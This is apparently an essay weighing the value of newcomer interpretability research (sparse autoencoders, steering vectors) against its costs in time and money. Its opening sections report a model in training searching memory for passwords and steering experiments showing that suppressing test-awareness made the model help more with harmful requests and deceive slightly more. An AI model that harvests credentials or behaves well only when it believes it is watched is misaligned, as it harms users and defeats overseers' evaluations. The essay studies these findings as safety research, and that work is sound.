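Steering Mythos Preview sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. Earlier in its training, the model once searched a computer's memory for passwords and other login details. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in the same situation, the model became less likely to do this and more likely to refuse. Weakening the feature also reduced the behaviour, but the model then tried ordinary ways of finishing the task. In some other situations, moderate strengthening made the model behave worse, while strong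 steering made it refuse.

Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both a risky action and disapproval of it. Weak steering may evoke the action, and stronger steering may evoke the disapproval too. Anthropic also found that, contrary to what their names suggest, vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model reasoned less before acting.

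### Checking whether a model behaves well only in tests

Steering is more useful for testing models than for everyday control. If a model can tell that it is in a test, its good behaviour may not continue in real use. Telling it that the situation is real may not help and could make it more suspicious. With steering, testers can instead suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

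Anthropic used this approach before releasing an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), DeepMind's interpretability team says the best method in that work was a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. This simple method is very close to what Turner's team did in 2023, and it did better than more elaborate tools.

For an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic made three vectors representing awareness of a test, awareness of monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. It made them by subtracting activations for pairs of similar prompts. One pair might describe an AI that knows it is in a test and an AI that doesn't. Anthropic then subtracted each vector at every layer. As a control, it did the same with vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

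Suppressing any of the three made the model mention tests less often and behave somewhat worse. The largest change was in how willingly it helped users with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, Mythos Preview behaved better overall than two earlier Claude models did without it.

This was valuable because it suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests, but most of it didn't. The result is still uncertain, because steering may not remove all awareness of a test or may change something else. The irrelevant vectors make it less likely that steering just damaged the model, but they can't rule out every side effect. Anthropic's separate attempt to measure test awareness with a vector gave noisy results that agreed only weakly with those from its tool for describing activations.

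Steering has also reached a product. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 listed steering vectors among the ways the company might make the model less helpful with building advanced AI. The company did not plan to tell users when this happened. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* reports that Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours after widespread criticism, and now visibly switches affected users to an older model. The episode shows that Anthropic considered steering practical enough for a product, but not that anyone benefited.

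### The follow-on cost

A successful idea can take far more labour after its discovery than before. If the newcomers' SAE paper took its five authors six months each of full-time work, that was two and a half researcher-years. If Anthropic's 17-person interpretability team spent half its time on SAEs for a year, that was eight and a half researcher-years at one company.

The computing costs were larger too. Training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of SAEs, took more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. That much computation would probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars at cloud prices, several times a six-month stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund.

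None of this work was necessarily wasted. Its net value is the value of everything the researchers produced with the new method, minus the value of what they would otherwise have done. Suppose 100 researchers work on SAEs for two years. If their work is 20% more valuable than what they would have done instead, the field gains the equivalent of 40 researcher-years. If it is 20% less valuable, the field loses 40. Either figure is many times the labour that went into the original paper, so a small mistake about a field's direction can lose more researcher time than the discovery took.

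### Did the field overinvest in SAEs?

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues said their team would give less priority to basic SAE research, and they speculated that the field was somewhat "over invested" in the method. They planned to study how training changes a model, how deliberately deceptive models work, and how models reason in writing. They still intended to use SAEs to investigate strange behaviour.

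Their main argument was about how large the original hopes were. Some researchers had wanted to list every concept in a model and check that none was dangerous, a plan they called enumerative safety. Even a modest chance that SAEs would make this possible would have made a large investment reasonable. By 2025 that success looked much less likely, because SAEs were missing concepts, splitting others in strange ways and losing information.

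The order of the work is a stronger reason than the disappointing results to think the field overinvested. AxBench appeared in January 2025, 15 months after Anthropic's first SAE paper, and DeepMind's results came two months later. Linear probes were already familiar and took little compute, and DeepMind's test used fewer than 9,000 prompts. Researchers could have run comparisons like these before putting so much effort into lowering reconstruction error.

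Researchers couldn't have run convincing tests of SAEs in 2023. The early SAEs were for very small models, and people would have learned little from a failure about better SAEs on larger models. Gemma Scope made good SAEs for a capable model public in August 2024, so for researchers outside the largest companies, the avoidable delay was probably closer to six months than 15.

### Was it worth learning the limits of SAEs?

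Negative results are valuable when they stop people from wasting time. Suppose DeepMind's eight authors spent three months on their study, or two researcher-years. If the study led 20 people to spend the next year on work that was 20% more valuable, it saved four researcher-years and was clearly worthwhile.

But those four years don't count toward the value of SAEs, because without the enthusiasm for SAEs there would have been much less wasted effort to prevent. The study limited the losses from that enthusiasm, and the people who ran it deserve the credit.

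Some of the lessons are useful beyond SAEs. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked, and now expect them to be a way to watch for unsafe behaviour that takes little compute. The field also learned that a neat, complete list of a model's concepts is much harder to get than many had hoped. Somebody would probably have tested that hope anyway, since the superposition hypothesis had made it attractive. As with the method itself, the newcomers can take credit only for getting the answer sooner.

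### The case against and the case for

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott gave one of the strongest sceptical arguments. They think that modern AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, which people can't expect to explain by tracing small parts. A model may take up a terabyte, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out almost all of it. They point to more than a decade of effort with few practical results, and treat DeepMind's disappointment with SAEs as part of this pattern.

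If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, SAEs were a detour, and better ones won't fix the problem. But their argument is much less damaging to steering. They recommend research like *Representation Engineering*, which Hendrycks co-wrote and which is very close to steering.

The argument also depends on what people want from interpretability. Partial explanations can be useful even if complete ones turn out to be impossible, just as a doctor can use a brain scan without understanding every cell in the brain. Marks defends SAEs on similar grounds. He calls them a tool for "fancy clustering" with some connection to a model's internal mechanisms, and argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions should be useful already.

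Marks expects most of the benefit to come where people can't collect data that isolates the thinking they want to detect. For example, it may be hard to find cases that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what it thinks people believe. A linear probe needs such cases, but with an SAE, a person might recognise the relevant features and remove the unwanted ones.

His team had shown something similar with a classifier that predicted people's jobs from short biographies and relied partly on their gender. The team removed SAE features connected with gender, without needing any examples labelled by gender. Later work found that just deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still thinks the general argument holds. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often, because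 people could put the effort they now spend on interpretability into collecting better data.

The main disagreement about the future value of SAEs is whether good examples of dangerous thinking will be easy to create. If they are, probes will usually be enough. Otherwise, a method that needs no labels could become very valuable, though it might be a successor to today's SAEs. The Mythos Preview results give some support to both sides, since SAEs helped investigators explore unexpected behaviour, but a newer tool detected thoughts that the SAE had missed.

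### Low, middle and high estimates

The two methods can be compared in researcher-years. A method has a benefit of 100 researcher-years if it and the work built on it are as valuable as 100 years of ordinary AI safety research by one person. Subtracting the researcher-years spent on the follow-on work gives *V*, the value of a hit before adjusting for how much of it the newcomers caused. Nobody has measured the benefit or the time spent on follow-on work, so the figures below are rough judgements.

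For SAEs, the table uses an assumed 200 researcher-years of follow-on work, about what 12 teams of 17 people would do in two years at half time. The assumed figure for steering is half that, because steering doesn't require researchers to train a large extra network.

| Method and estimate | Benefit | Follow-on cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, low | 150 | 200 | −50 |
| SAEs, middle | 300 | 200 | 100 |
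| SAEs, high | 1,200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Steering, low | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Steering, middle | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Steering, high | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The low estimate for SAEs assumes that probes, searches of training data and careful reading would have found almost everything SAEs found. It also assumes that researchers learned useful skills and lessons but would have achieved more on other topics. In the middle estimate, SAEs remain useful for finding flawed data and investigating surprising behaviour, and they help companies fix some training problems sooner. The high estimate requires SAEs, or a method that grew out of them, to reveal serious dangers in advanced models that simpler tools miss.

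The low estimate for steering applies if written instructions and fine-tuning are better for nearly all practical purposes and steering tests rarely change anyone's decision. The middle estimate applies if steering stays a standard way to check whether models behave well only in tests, and sometimes leads a company to correct a problem. The high estimate applies if such a check stops a company from releasing a dangerous model that had passed its other tests.

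Based on evidence up to late 2026, the value of SAEs probably falls between the low and middle estimates, and the value of steering is close to the middle one. Steering did badly in AxBench too, but it has a use in safety testing that written instructions can't easily replace. Anthropic could improve the estimate for SAEs by running linear probes and a text-reading AI on the same Mythos Preview transcripts, then counting the serious problems that only the SAEs flagged.

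## What the newcomers' time cost

The gains from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and steering have to justify the time newcomers spent on every attempt, including forgotten ones. Nobody kept good records of the attempts, so any estimate of their number relies on programme reports, and on guesses for attempts the reports don't cover.

### How many projects there were

A project here means a piece of research with its own question, led by someone new to the field, whether or not they published anything. Each project counts once, even if it passed through several programmes. Otherwise the same work could easily count twice. For example, 42 scholars from MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort asked the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue their research, and 30 got it.

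The best figures come from MATS, which had 60 scholars in summer 2023. About a fifth of their final projects were on mechanistic interpretability, or 12 if each scholar had one project. The next cohort had 63 scholars. In the programme's report on that cohort, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues put the share of talks on mechanistic interpretability at 37%, or about 23 scholars.

The earlier cohorts are harder to count. MATS later surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. This implies about 157 alumni, 97 of them from before summer 2023. If between 20% and 37% of those 97 worked on mechanistic interpretability, they add 19 to 36 people. The summer 2024 cohort adds another 12 to 22, assuming it had about 60 scholars and a similar mix of topics. The total is roughly 65 to 95 people, or 50 to 90 projects, since some worked in pairs.

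Nanda also trained people who never became his scholars. Before the winter 2023–24 programme, he took on 30 trainees for about a month, had them do a two-week research sprint in pairs, and kept ten as scholars. About ten projects therefore ended after the sprint. He had also trained people for the two previous cohorts.

At ARENA, the coding course in London, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. ARENA had 11 participants in early 2024 and 33 that autumn, when final projects lasted a week. If between a third and seven-eighths of these 44 people each did an interpretability project alone, that adds 15 to 38 projects.

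The other figures are guesses. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report covers 141 grants in about ten months, on all topics. If a fifth of them went to newcomers in interpretability, that would be about 28 grants, but some of those people are already counted under MATS. For hackathons, the table uses a range of 50 to 150 interpretability entries over the three years. The figure for spare-time projects is the most uncertain. On the public spreadsheet for Nanda's list, only about half a dozen people left notes beside the 94 problems in the first three topics. One of them had made a "rushed and crude" start at a hackathon and hoped to continue.

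The table measures time in newcomer-years, each of which is one newcomer working full time for a year of 48 weeks.

| Route | Projects | Newcomer-years | Main source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS research | 50–90 | 26–38 | Cohort reports, partly extrapolated |
| Nanda's trainees who did not go on | 10–30 | 2–6 | One cohort, extrapolated to three |
| ARENA final projects | 30–50 | 1 | Participant numbers, with a guessed share |
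| Hackathon entries | 50–150 | 1–4 | Guess |
| Grants to individuals outside MATS | 20–60 | 10–30 | Mostly a guess |
| Spare-time projects | 50–200 | 3–13 | Guess |
| Total | 210–580 | 43–92 | |

The MATS figure assumes an average of 19 weeks per scholar, because research in the winter programme lasted ten weeks and 36 of the 63 scholars won places in an extension of about 16 weeks. The table also assumes six months for each grant, five weeks for each of Nanda's trainees, three weeks for each spare-time project, and two days for each of three people on every hackathon entry.

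The middle of the range is about 400 projects and 70 newcomer-years. MATS research and individual grants make up little more than a quarter of the projects but about three-quarters of the time. The other 285 or so projects took only about 15 newcomer-years in total, or less than three weeks each. Open entry therefore took little of the newcomers' time, even if nearly all of it failed. The longer projects were mostly those with selected participants, and these also produced the newcomers' contributions to SAEs and steering.

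The totals leave out people who applied and were rejected. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and at most 16, making progress on a small open problem. If 100 people did this for one cohort, they would have spent about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. Some of them probably learned something, but few of their results were likely to be useful to anyone else.

### The money

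MATS said each scholar cost about $35,000, not counting staff time, in the year it had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. At that rate, 65 to 95 people would cost $2.3 million to $3.3 million. Between 20 and 60 individual grants of $40,000 would add $0.8 million to $2.4 million. The newcomer projects therefore cost about $3 million to $6 million, not counting staff, ARENA and hackathons.

The cost of a place has changed little since. Kidd asked donors for $35,000 per scholar for summer 2025 and later put the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800. In summer 2026 MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Computing was close to free for many of the early projects, but it no longer is.

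### Segerie's complaint

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that too many junior researchers were choosing the field. He taught at bootcamps called ML4Good, where students in the last three rounds had all started out interested in interpretability, and he thought he had steered too many people towards it himself.

His main evidence was that 14 of the 16 projects at ARENA were on interpretability. He also had figures from Apart Research, whose interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. Interpretability mentors at MATS were among the hardest to get a place with, and he worried that people who tried hard and failed would lose motivation.

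Segerie accepted that interpretability was very good at attracting technical people to AI safety, but he thought most of them should then move to other work unless they were unusually well suited to interpretability. He preferred technical work for AI governance, demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail) and public outreach. Because everyone was so uncertain about what would work, he wanted researchers to pursue a range of approaches.

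The ARENA figure partly reflects what the students had just learned. That six-week round covered neural networks, transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and training at scale. Of these, interpretability is probably the easiest to turn into a small safety project. The hackathon ratio has a similar weakness, because Nanda had written a guide and free code for people who wanted to spend a weekend on interpretability.

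People who stayed in the field longer did not always keep working on mechanistic interpretability. At MATS that same summer, only a fifth of final projects were on it, while a third were on demonstrations or on evaluations, which test what models can do. Interpretability's share was thus largest where projects took the least time.

This changed the following winter. Kidd said in a discussion of the report by Rocket and colleagues that 44% of the scholars had worked on interpretability of some kind. Another 18% had worked on evaluations and demonstrations, 17% on supervising AI systems or limiting the damage they could do, 8% on the theory of agents and 3% on formal verification. MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and planned to reduce its share in the next cohort.

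One cohort could noticeably change the balance of such a small field. MATS estimated that the world had about 500 technical AI safety researchers, and its 23 or so scholars in mechanistic interpretability equaled almost 5% of that number.

### Ngo's reply

In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's post, Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie's way of judging research. He argued that major discoveries open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought people in AI safety spend too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they want. He wanted them to look for research that gives useful feedback now and see where it leads.

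He also called interpretability the "clear best bet" for a more principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this alone was enough to recommend it. But he conceded that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight, judging by Segerie's numbers for junior researchers.

Ngo was defending the existence of the field, and Segerie had also said that some people should work on it. They disagreed about how to justify research, but it matters more here that Ngo conceded Segerie's point that too many beginners were choosing interpretability. If nobody can foresee breakthroughs, it is hard to justify putting 14 of 16 projects into one field, since the next breakthrough might come from another.

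A defender of these projects could answer that interpretability gives beginners faster feedback than other fields. This is a good reason to give it more than an equal share of newcomers' time. The reason weakens as more people join the field, because the return on one more project can fall while the average return stays high.

### What Segerie changed his mind about

Segerie later reviewed his own post claim by claim, giving a rough probability that each was right. He had become more optimistic about progress in interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and *Representation Engineering*. He thought he had been overconfident in dismissing control through a model's activations as just another form of prompting or fine-tuning. He also thought he had been too dismissive of the value of understanding models, and probably wrong to fear that publishing interpretability research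 would do more harm than good.

But he was more than 90% confident that he had been right to want a wider mix of research, and he thought most of the alternatives he had recommended had since done more for safety. He still couldn't name a technique from mechanistic interpretability that outperformed older methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

The review is good evidence that SAEs surprised an informed critic, because he was admitting a mistake, but it is weaker evidence that his alternatives did better. By then he had co-founded an organisation to work on those alternatives, and he gave no common measure for comparing them with interpretability. He also changed his mind mostly about whether the research was feasible. Someone can accept that SAEs worked better than expected and still think most of the people studying them should have done something else.

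Segerie was pleased that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good had broadened what they taught, and the courses have stayed broad. In January 2026 ARENA gave one week to transformers and mechanistic interpretability together, one to reinforcement learning and one to evaluations. According to MATS, applicants in 2026 could choose among empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory, and computing infrastructure, and about 2,200 people applied for some 120 places. These options don't show how many researchers work in each field, but a newcomer in 2026 had many more ways into AI safety than one in early 2023.

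### The price of an hour

Rocket and colleagues report that alumni surveyed by MATS would have joined the programme for $13.50 an hour on average, an average that includes the 35% who would have joined for nothing. The programme's winter stipend worked out at $30 an hour.

The third price comes from scholars' answers to a survey question about their research managers, the staff who help them keep their projects on track. Scholars estimated how large a grant would have been as valuable to them as the meetings with their manager, and how many productive hours the meetings had gained them. Among those who gained any time, the answers imply a value of $160 an hour. Ten weeks of full-time work therefore cost $5,400, $12,000 or $64,000, depending on which of the three prices is used.

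The opportunity cost of the newcomers' time depends on what they would have done instead, and none of these prices measures that. The two lower prices show how little pay it takes to attract someone who already wants to do the work, and the highest shows what scholars thought their own time was worth.

MATS asked its scholars what they would have done without the program. In winter 2023–24, 24% said they would have done safety research alone, 13% would have done it with a mentor, 21% would have worked at a technology company outside safety, and 13% would have taken classes. The summer 2023 scholars could choose several answers. Half said they might have done research on their own, 46% might have studied by themselves, and 41% might have worked at a technology company. One expected to be supporting research on making AI more capable. People who think such research is dangerous would count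 that scholar's move to MATS as a gain.

Seventeen of the summer scholars also compared MATS with their other plans. Nine thought they would have spent the time somewhat less usefully without it, and eight much less usefully. But the question was optional, and people who have just enjoyed a programme are likely to think well of it.

A rough calculation from the winter answers assumes that research without a mentor is half as valuable as research at MATS, research with a mentor is equally valuable, and everything else contributes nothing to safety. On these assumptions, the average scholar gave up 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.13 × 1, or about a quarter, of the safety research they could do at MATS. The calculation gives an engineering job no value, which is wrong for anyone who also cares about the software the engineer would have written.

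A quarter is the right figure only if the alternative is having no programme. Segerie wanted the same people to enter AI safety but work on other things. They would still have had mentors and stipends, so by doing interpretability they gave up everything they would have achieved in the other field. The opportunity cost of the same 70 newcomer-years can therefore be low or high, depending on whether the decision is about running a programme at all or about which field the newcomers should work in.

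To compare the newcomers' time with the value of SAEs and steering, we need to convert it into years of ordinary safety research. Beginners are slower and need more help, so suppose one of their years is worth half of an ordinary researcher's. The 70 newcomer-years are then worth 35 researcher-years if the newcomers would otherwise have worked in another safety field, and about 9 if there would otherwise have been no programme. Both figures would double if newcomers were as productive as ordinary researchers.

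### Mentors

Mentors' time costs more than newcomers' time. Rocket and colleagues used the same questions about research managers to calculate that mentors valued their own time at $690 an hour, more than four times as much as scholars valued theirs. Only a few mentors answered, so the figure is rough.

The average scholar reported communicating with their mentor for about three hours a week. Over ten weeks, that is 30 hours, worth $20,700 at the mentors' price of $690 an hour, compared with $64,000 for the scholar's own time at $160 an hour. For 80 scholars, the mentors' time comes to 2,400 hours, or a year and a quarter of full-time work. If each mentor hour is worth four newcomer hours, this adds about five newcomer-years, or between two and three researcher-years. Choosing scholars and supervising the extension took additional time.

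MATS has described mentor time as its limiting constraint. In winter 2023–24, though, it ran out of money first, so it could not admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted. Even so, 95% of the mentors who answered a survey said that time spent on another scholar would have come out of their own projects, and a fifth said it would have left less time for their other scholars.

Mentoring can also produce research the mentor would not have done alone. When MATS asked mentors about the biggest difference their mentoring had made, one, presumably Turner, named "the whole line of steering vectors" and the maze research. This is a reason to credit the programme with more than a 4% counterfactual share of steering, the figure that seemed generous for the newcomers' labour alone. But fewer mentors than expected said the programme had advanced their own research. MATS thought many first-time mentors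 had hoped to achieve more than was possible in ten weeks.

### Nanda on who should join

Nanda did more than almost anyone to bring beginners into mechanistic interpretability, so his later doubts are especially informative. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said people should expect the field to be "disproportionately oversubscribed", mainly because its puzzles are unusually fascinating and it has better teaching material than newer areas such as AI control. AI control looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users.

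He wanted more talented people in every part of AI safety, including his own. He had become less hopeful about fully understanding a model but more hopeful about modest, practical uses, and he did not think that joining his field had become much less valuable overall.

Nanda also argued that critics overestimate how easily people can move between fields. He thought he would be much less effective elsewhere, because he is motivated by quick feedback and by the kind of problem interpretability offers. He said some people are like this, but anyone who is fairly indifferent between fields should probably choose a more neglected one.

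The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that a 19- or 20-year-old would be very good at one branch of AI safety and bad at another. Nanda admitted he had no experimental evidence. He thought some people are so driven and flexible that they would do well almost anywhere, while others are excellent at experiments or care about one particular subject. He also thought the best junior researchers are far better than merely good ones, and that it is less clear that such exceptional ability carries over to another field.

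If research in a neglected field is worth 50% more than interpretability research of the same quality, someone equally good at both would produce 50% more value by moving. But someone only 60% as productive in the neglected field would produce 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9 times as much value there, and should stay. If most beginners would be about equally good at either, leaving them all in interpretability would waste more talent than moving them all, though moving them all would still waste some.

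Nanda's admission that the field is oversubscribed is credible, since he leads a team in it and wrote much of its teaching material. The same role calls for more caution about his claim about fit, which gives people a reason to stay. The claim is also hard for beginners to use, because many had tried only interpretability and couldn't know how well they would do elsewhere. Nanda recommended trying several fields and applying widely, because people are bad at judging where they fit.

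He also pointed out that a field can't grow just because more people want to join it. Teams can hire only so fast, and mentors can supervise only so many people. Nanda had supervised about 50. In 2023, Segerie's alternatives would have run into the same limits, perhaps sooner, because some of those fields had fewer experienced people. A realistic alternative to the interpretability boom was probably a gradual shift, like the one MATS began in 2024, rather than an immediate move by most of the beginners.

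### Training as a return

A failed project can still teach someone how to do research. MATS reports that 49% of the 72 alumni who answered the survey of its first four cohorts were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one was working on making AI more capable. Even if nobody who didn't answer had stayed in safety, those two groups, 78% of respondents, would still make up 36% of all alumni. More recently, MATS said that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security.

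Those numbers don't show how many people MATS brought into the field. Many applicants already wanted to work on safety, and in winter 2023–24 more than a third of scholars would have been doing safety research anyway. The answers about publications are more useful because they concern the programme's effect. 68% of alumni had published alignment research during or since MATS, and 78% of respondents said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without it. But the 78% includes people who answered only "possibly", and nearly half of the publications were forum posts.

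The training also had downsides. One former machine learning engineer thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their job. Another alumnus came away feeling that they had no place in AI safety, and became less involved.

Alumni credit MATS with helping them get jobs as well as teaching them skills. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 people credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Skills make a person more productive wherever they work. A better résumé or reference may only help one applicant get a job that another good applicant would otherwise have had. It adds to safety research only if the employer makes a better choice, or if the person would otherwise have left the field. The survey was voluntary, and engaged and successful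 alumni were more likely to answer.

Participants in ARENA's sixth round estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them about 10.8 weeks, and ARENA taught it in four. By that estimate, they saved nearly seven weeks, much more than the one week spent on a final project that fails. But most of the saving came from the teaching, which students would have received whatever project topic they chose. At the end of the previous round, ARENA counted 19 participants who were applying or planning to apply for full-time technical safety jobs, besides those who already had other plans.

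The value of training depends most on how many people it brings into the field. Suppose one in ten of the 80 or so MATS scholars in mechanistic interpretability would otherwise never have worked on AI safety, and that these eight people each do three years of ordinary research. That is 24 researcher-years, about as much as the low estimate of steering's total benefit after subtracting the follow-on work. If the share were one in 40, the total would be 6 researcher-years. We can't tell from the surveys which share is closer, because they didn't track similar people who failed to get in.

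### Would another field have taught them as much?

Critics can accept all of this and reply that the same people would have learned as much by working on evaluations or AI control. For MATS scholars, this is probably right. Scholars in every field the programme covers can gain résumé entries, connections and mentors' references, as well as most of the same practical experience of planning experiments, writing code and presenting results. Nanda gives the example of Cody Rushing, who trained with him at MATS and then worked full time on control at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. If training in interpretability can prepare someone for control work, training in control from the start should prepare them at least as well.

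Interpretability had an advantage for people without a mentor because it was easy to start alone. For this reason, Nanda thinks that someone struggling to get into any safety field might still benefit from learning some interpretability. Control had much less to offer a beginner working alone in 2022 or 2023. But about three-quarters of the newcomers' time went into MATS research and individual grants, and many of the people doing that work had mentors or could have found them. The advantage therefore applies mainly to the cheapest projects.

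Another possible advantage is that interpretability draws people into AI safety. Some technically minded people came because it fascinated them, and would have ignored a course on governance or control. Nanda thinks that many people now in the field would otherwise not be doing safety research, and that he may be one of them. This supports using interpretability to introduce people to AI safety, as Segerie still does by putting it early in his seminars, but they don't need to spend the next six months on it.

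The benefit of training, like the opportunity cost, therefore depends on what we assume the newcomers would have done instead. The table gives the middle estimates in years of ordinary safety research. It includes mentors' time only in the first row, because newcomers would also have needed mentors in another field.

| What would have happened instead | Research given up | Research gained through training | Net cost of time |
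|---|---|---|---|
| No programmes or grants | 12 | 24 | −12 |
| The same people in another safety field | 35 | 0 | 35 |

The programmes may have produced a net gain in researcher time compared with having no programmes at all, even before counting SAEs and steering. If the same people would otherwise have worked on something else, the programmes displaced about 35 researcher-years of that work. That estimate is somewhat too high if Nanda is right about fit. If a third of the newcomers would have been only half as productive in another field, it falls to about 29.

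Defenders of the newcomer projects tend to make the first comparison, and critics like Segerie the second. Under the first, the opportunity cost is low, but the training newcomers received should also be counted. Under the second, the opportunity cost is high, and the training shouldn't be subtracted from it because people would have received it anyway. The hits-based argument is about interpretability in particular, so it has to hold under both comparisons.

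## What weak results cost everyone else

Newcomers and their mentors chose to spend time on these projects, but the projects also burdened other people. A weak, wrong or redundant result can waste readers' and reviewers' time, mislead later researchers, make better work harder to find, and give outsiders a false idea of what interpretability can do. These four harms make up *n*, the harm from noise in the formula for net value.

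### Reading and reviewing

The time people spend reading weak results is the easiest loss to measure. A forum could multiply each post's views by the average reading time, and a conference could ask reviewers to log their hours. Nobody seems to have published such figures for newcomers' interpretability work.

Reviewing for large conferences can take a great deal of time. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that AAAI, a general AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. The organisers reduced the number of papers per programme committee member by about a third, but only by tripling the committee to 28,000 people. If three reviewers spend three hours each on every paper, the total is about 260,000 hours, or 136 years of full-time work. Early-career researchers do much of this work unpaid.

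Newcomers to interpretability added very little to the burden of reading weak work between 2022 and 2024. Many of them posted on forums or published nothing. Unlike reviewers, who have to finish a paper, forum readers can give up on a bad post after one paragraph.

### Three explanations of one small network

Wrong results can do much more harm than wasting readers' time if other researchers build on them. To measure this harm, someone would have to check which of the papers that cite a mistaken result depend on the mistake. One well-documented chain of corrections in interpretability starts with a MATS project.

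Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied small networks that combine operations. In one task, the network received two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and had to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Bilal Chughtai, the trainee, led the project and ran all the experiments. Nanda supervised and developed the full version of the proposed algorithm from an idea of Sam Marks's.

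They concluded that the network turns each reordering into a matrix (a table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with every possible answer. Adding hours on a clock can be done the same way. Adding 5 hours to 9 o'clock turns the hand by 270 degrees and then by 150, for a total of 420 degrees, which leaves it at 60. To test a possible answer, we turn the hand back by that answer's angle. The answer's score is twice the cosine of the angle that remains. Two o'clock scores highest, at 2, because it leaves 0 degrees. Three o'clock leaves 30 degrees and scores 1.73.

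The evidence looked strong. Two patterns that the theory predicted explained 85% of the variation in the network's outputs. When the team removed the part of the activations that seemed to hold the main matrix product, the network did much worse than guessing. They also trained 50 networks on the same task and found that different networks used different matrices, which they took as evidence for a weak form of universality, in which networks share a general method but not the details.

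Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up exactly and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, which tracks whether a reordering is odd or even. Instead, almost every neuron responded to a coset, here a set such as "all reorderings that move object 1 to place 5". In their example, each of the two inputs contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron. The contributions cancel in five of the 25 possible combinations, exactly when the combined reordering moves object 1 to place 5. With enough such neurons, the network can compute where every object ends up.

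Most of the first team's evidence fitted this explanation as well as it fitted the matrix explanation, so Stander and colleagues looked for tests that could distinguish them. A coset neuron only has to separate zero from everything else, but ReLU loses some of that information by turning negative numbers into zero. If the coset explanation is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help. The replacement reduced the network's average loss by a factor of about five million, which the matrix explanation does not predict.

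In the next study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wilson Wu (not the Wu behind AxBench), Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. The network learns a symmetrical set of points, like the corners of a tetrahedron, and each reordering swaps the points around. This explains both the matrix patterns and the cosets. It also explains why networks in the first paper learned one of two patterns much more often, though the two seemed equally complex. The more common pattern needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100.

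Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test, based on the idea that researchers who understand a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. The team turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and ran the programs on 100 networks. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try all the inputs. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and the team claims to understand only about half of the 100. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, though the team warns that their program for it may have been too pessimistic.

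They also repeated some of Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that the coset explanation could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing those experiments was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, although failing them could have shown it to be wrong.

This looks more like normal progress than waste. Each team kept most of its predecessors' observations and replaced the explanation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which cites all three papers, has since proved that in an idealised version of the training, each neuron almost always settles on a single pattern of the kind Chughtai reported. The first team also helped its critics. Chughtai discussed the project with them, and Nanda told them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

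But it took 11 researchers and three papers until late 2024 to explain about half of a set of networks with one hidden layer. Stander and colleagues say they needed extensive effort just to find out why they disagreed with the first team. Peer reviewers at a leading conference accepted the first paper without catching the mistake. The results have no practical use so far.

The example is also unusually favourable. Mathematicians understand reorderings completely, so other teams could check every claim, and the first paper was prominent enough to attract critics. A mistake about a real language model in an obscure post would be harder to find, and fewer people would look for it, but fewer people would also build on it.

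### Good work that goes unnoticed

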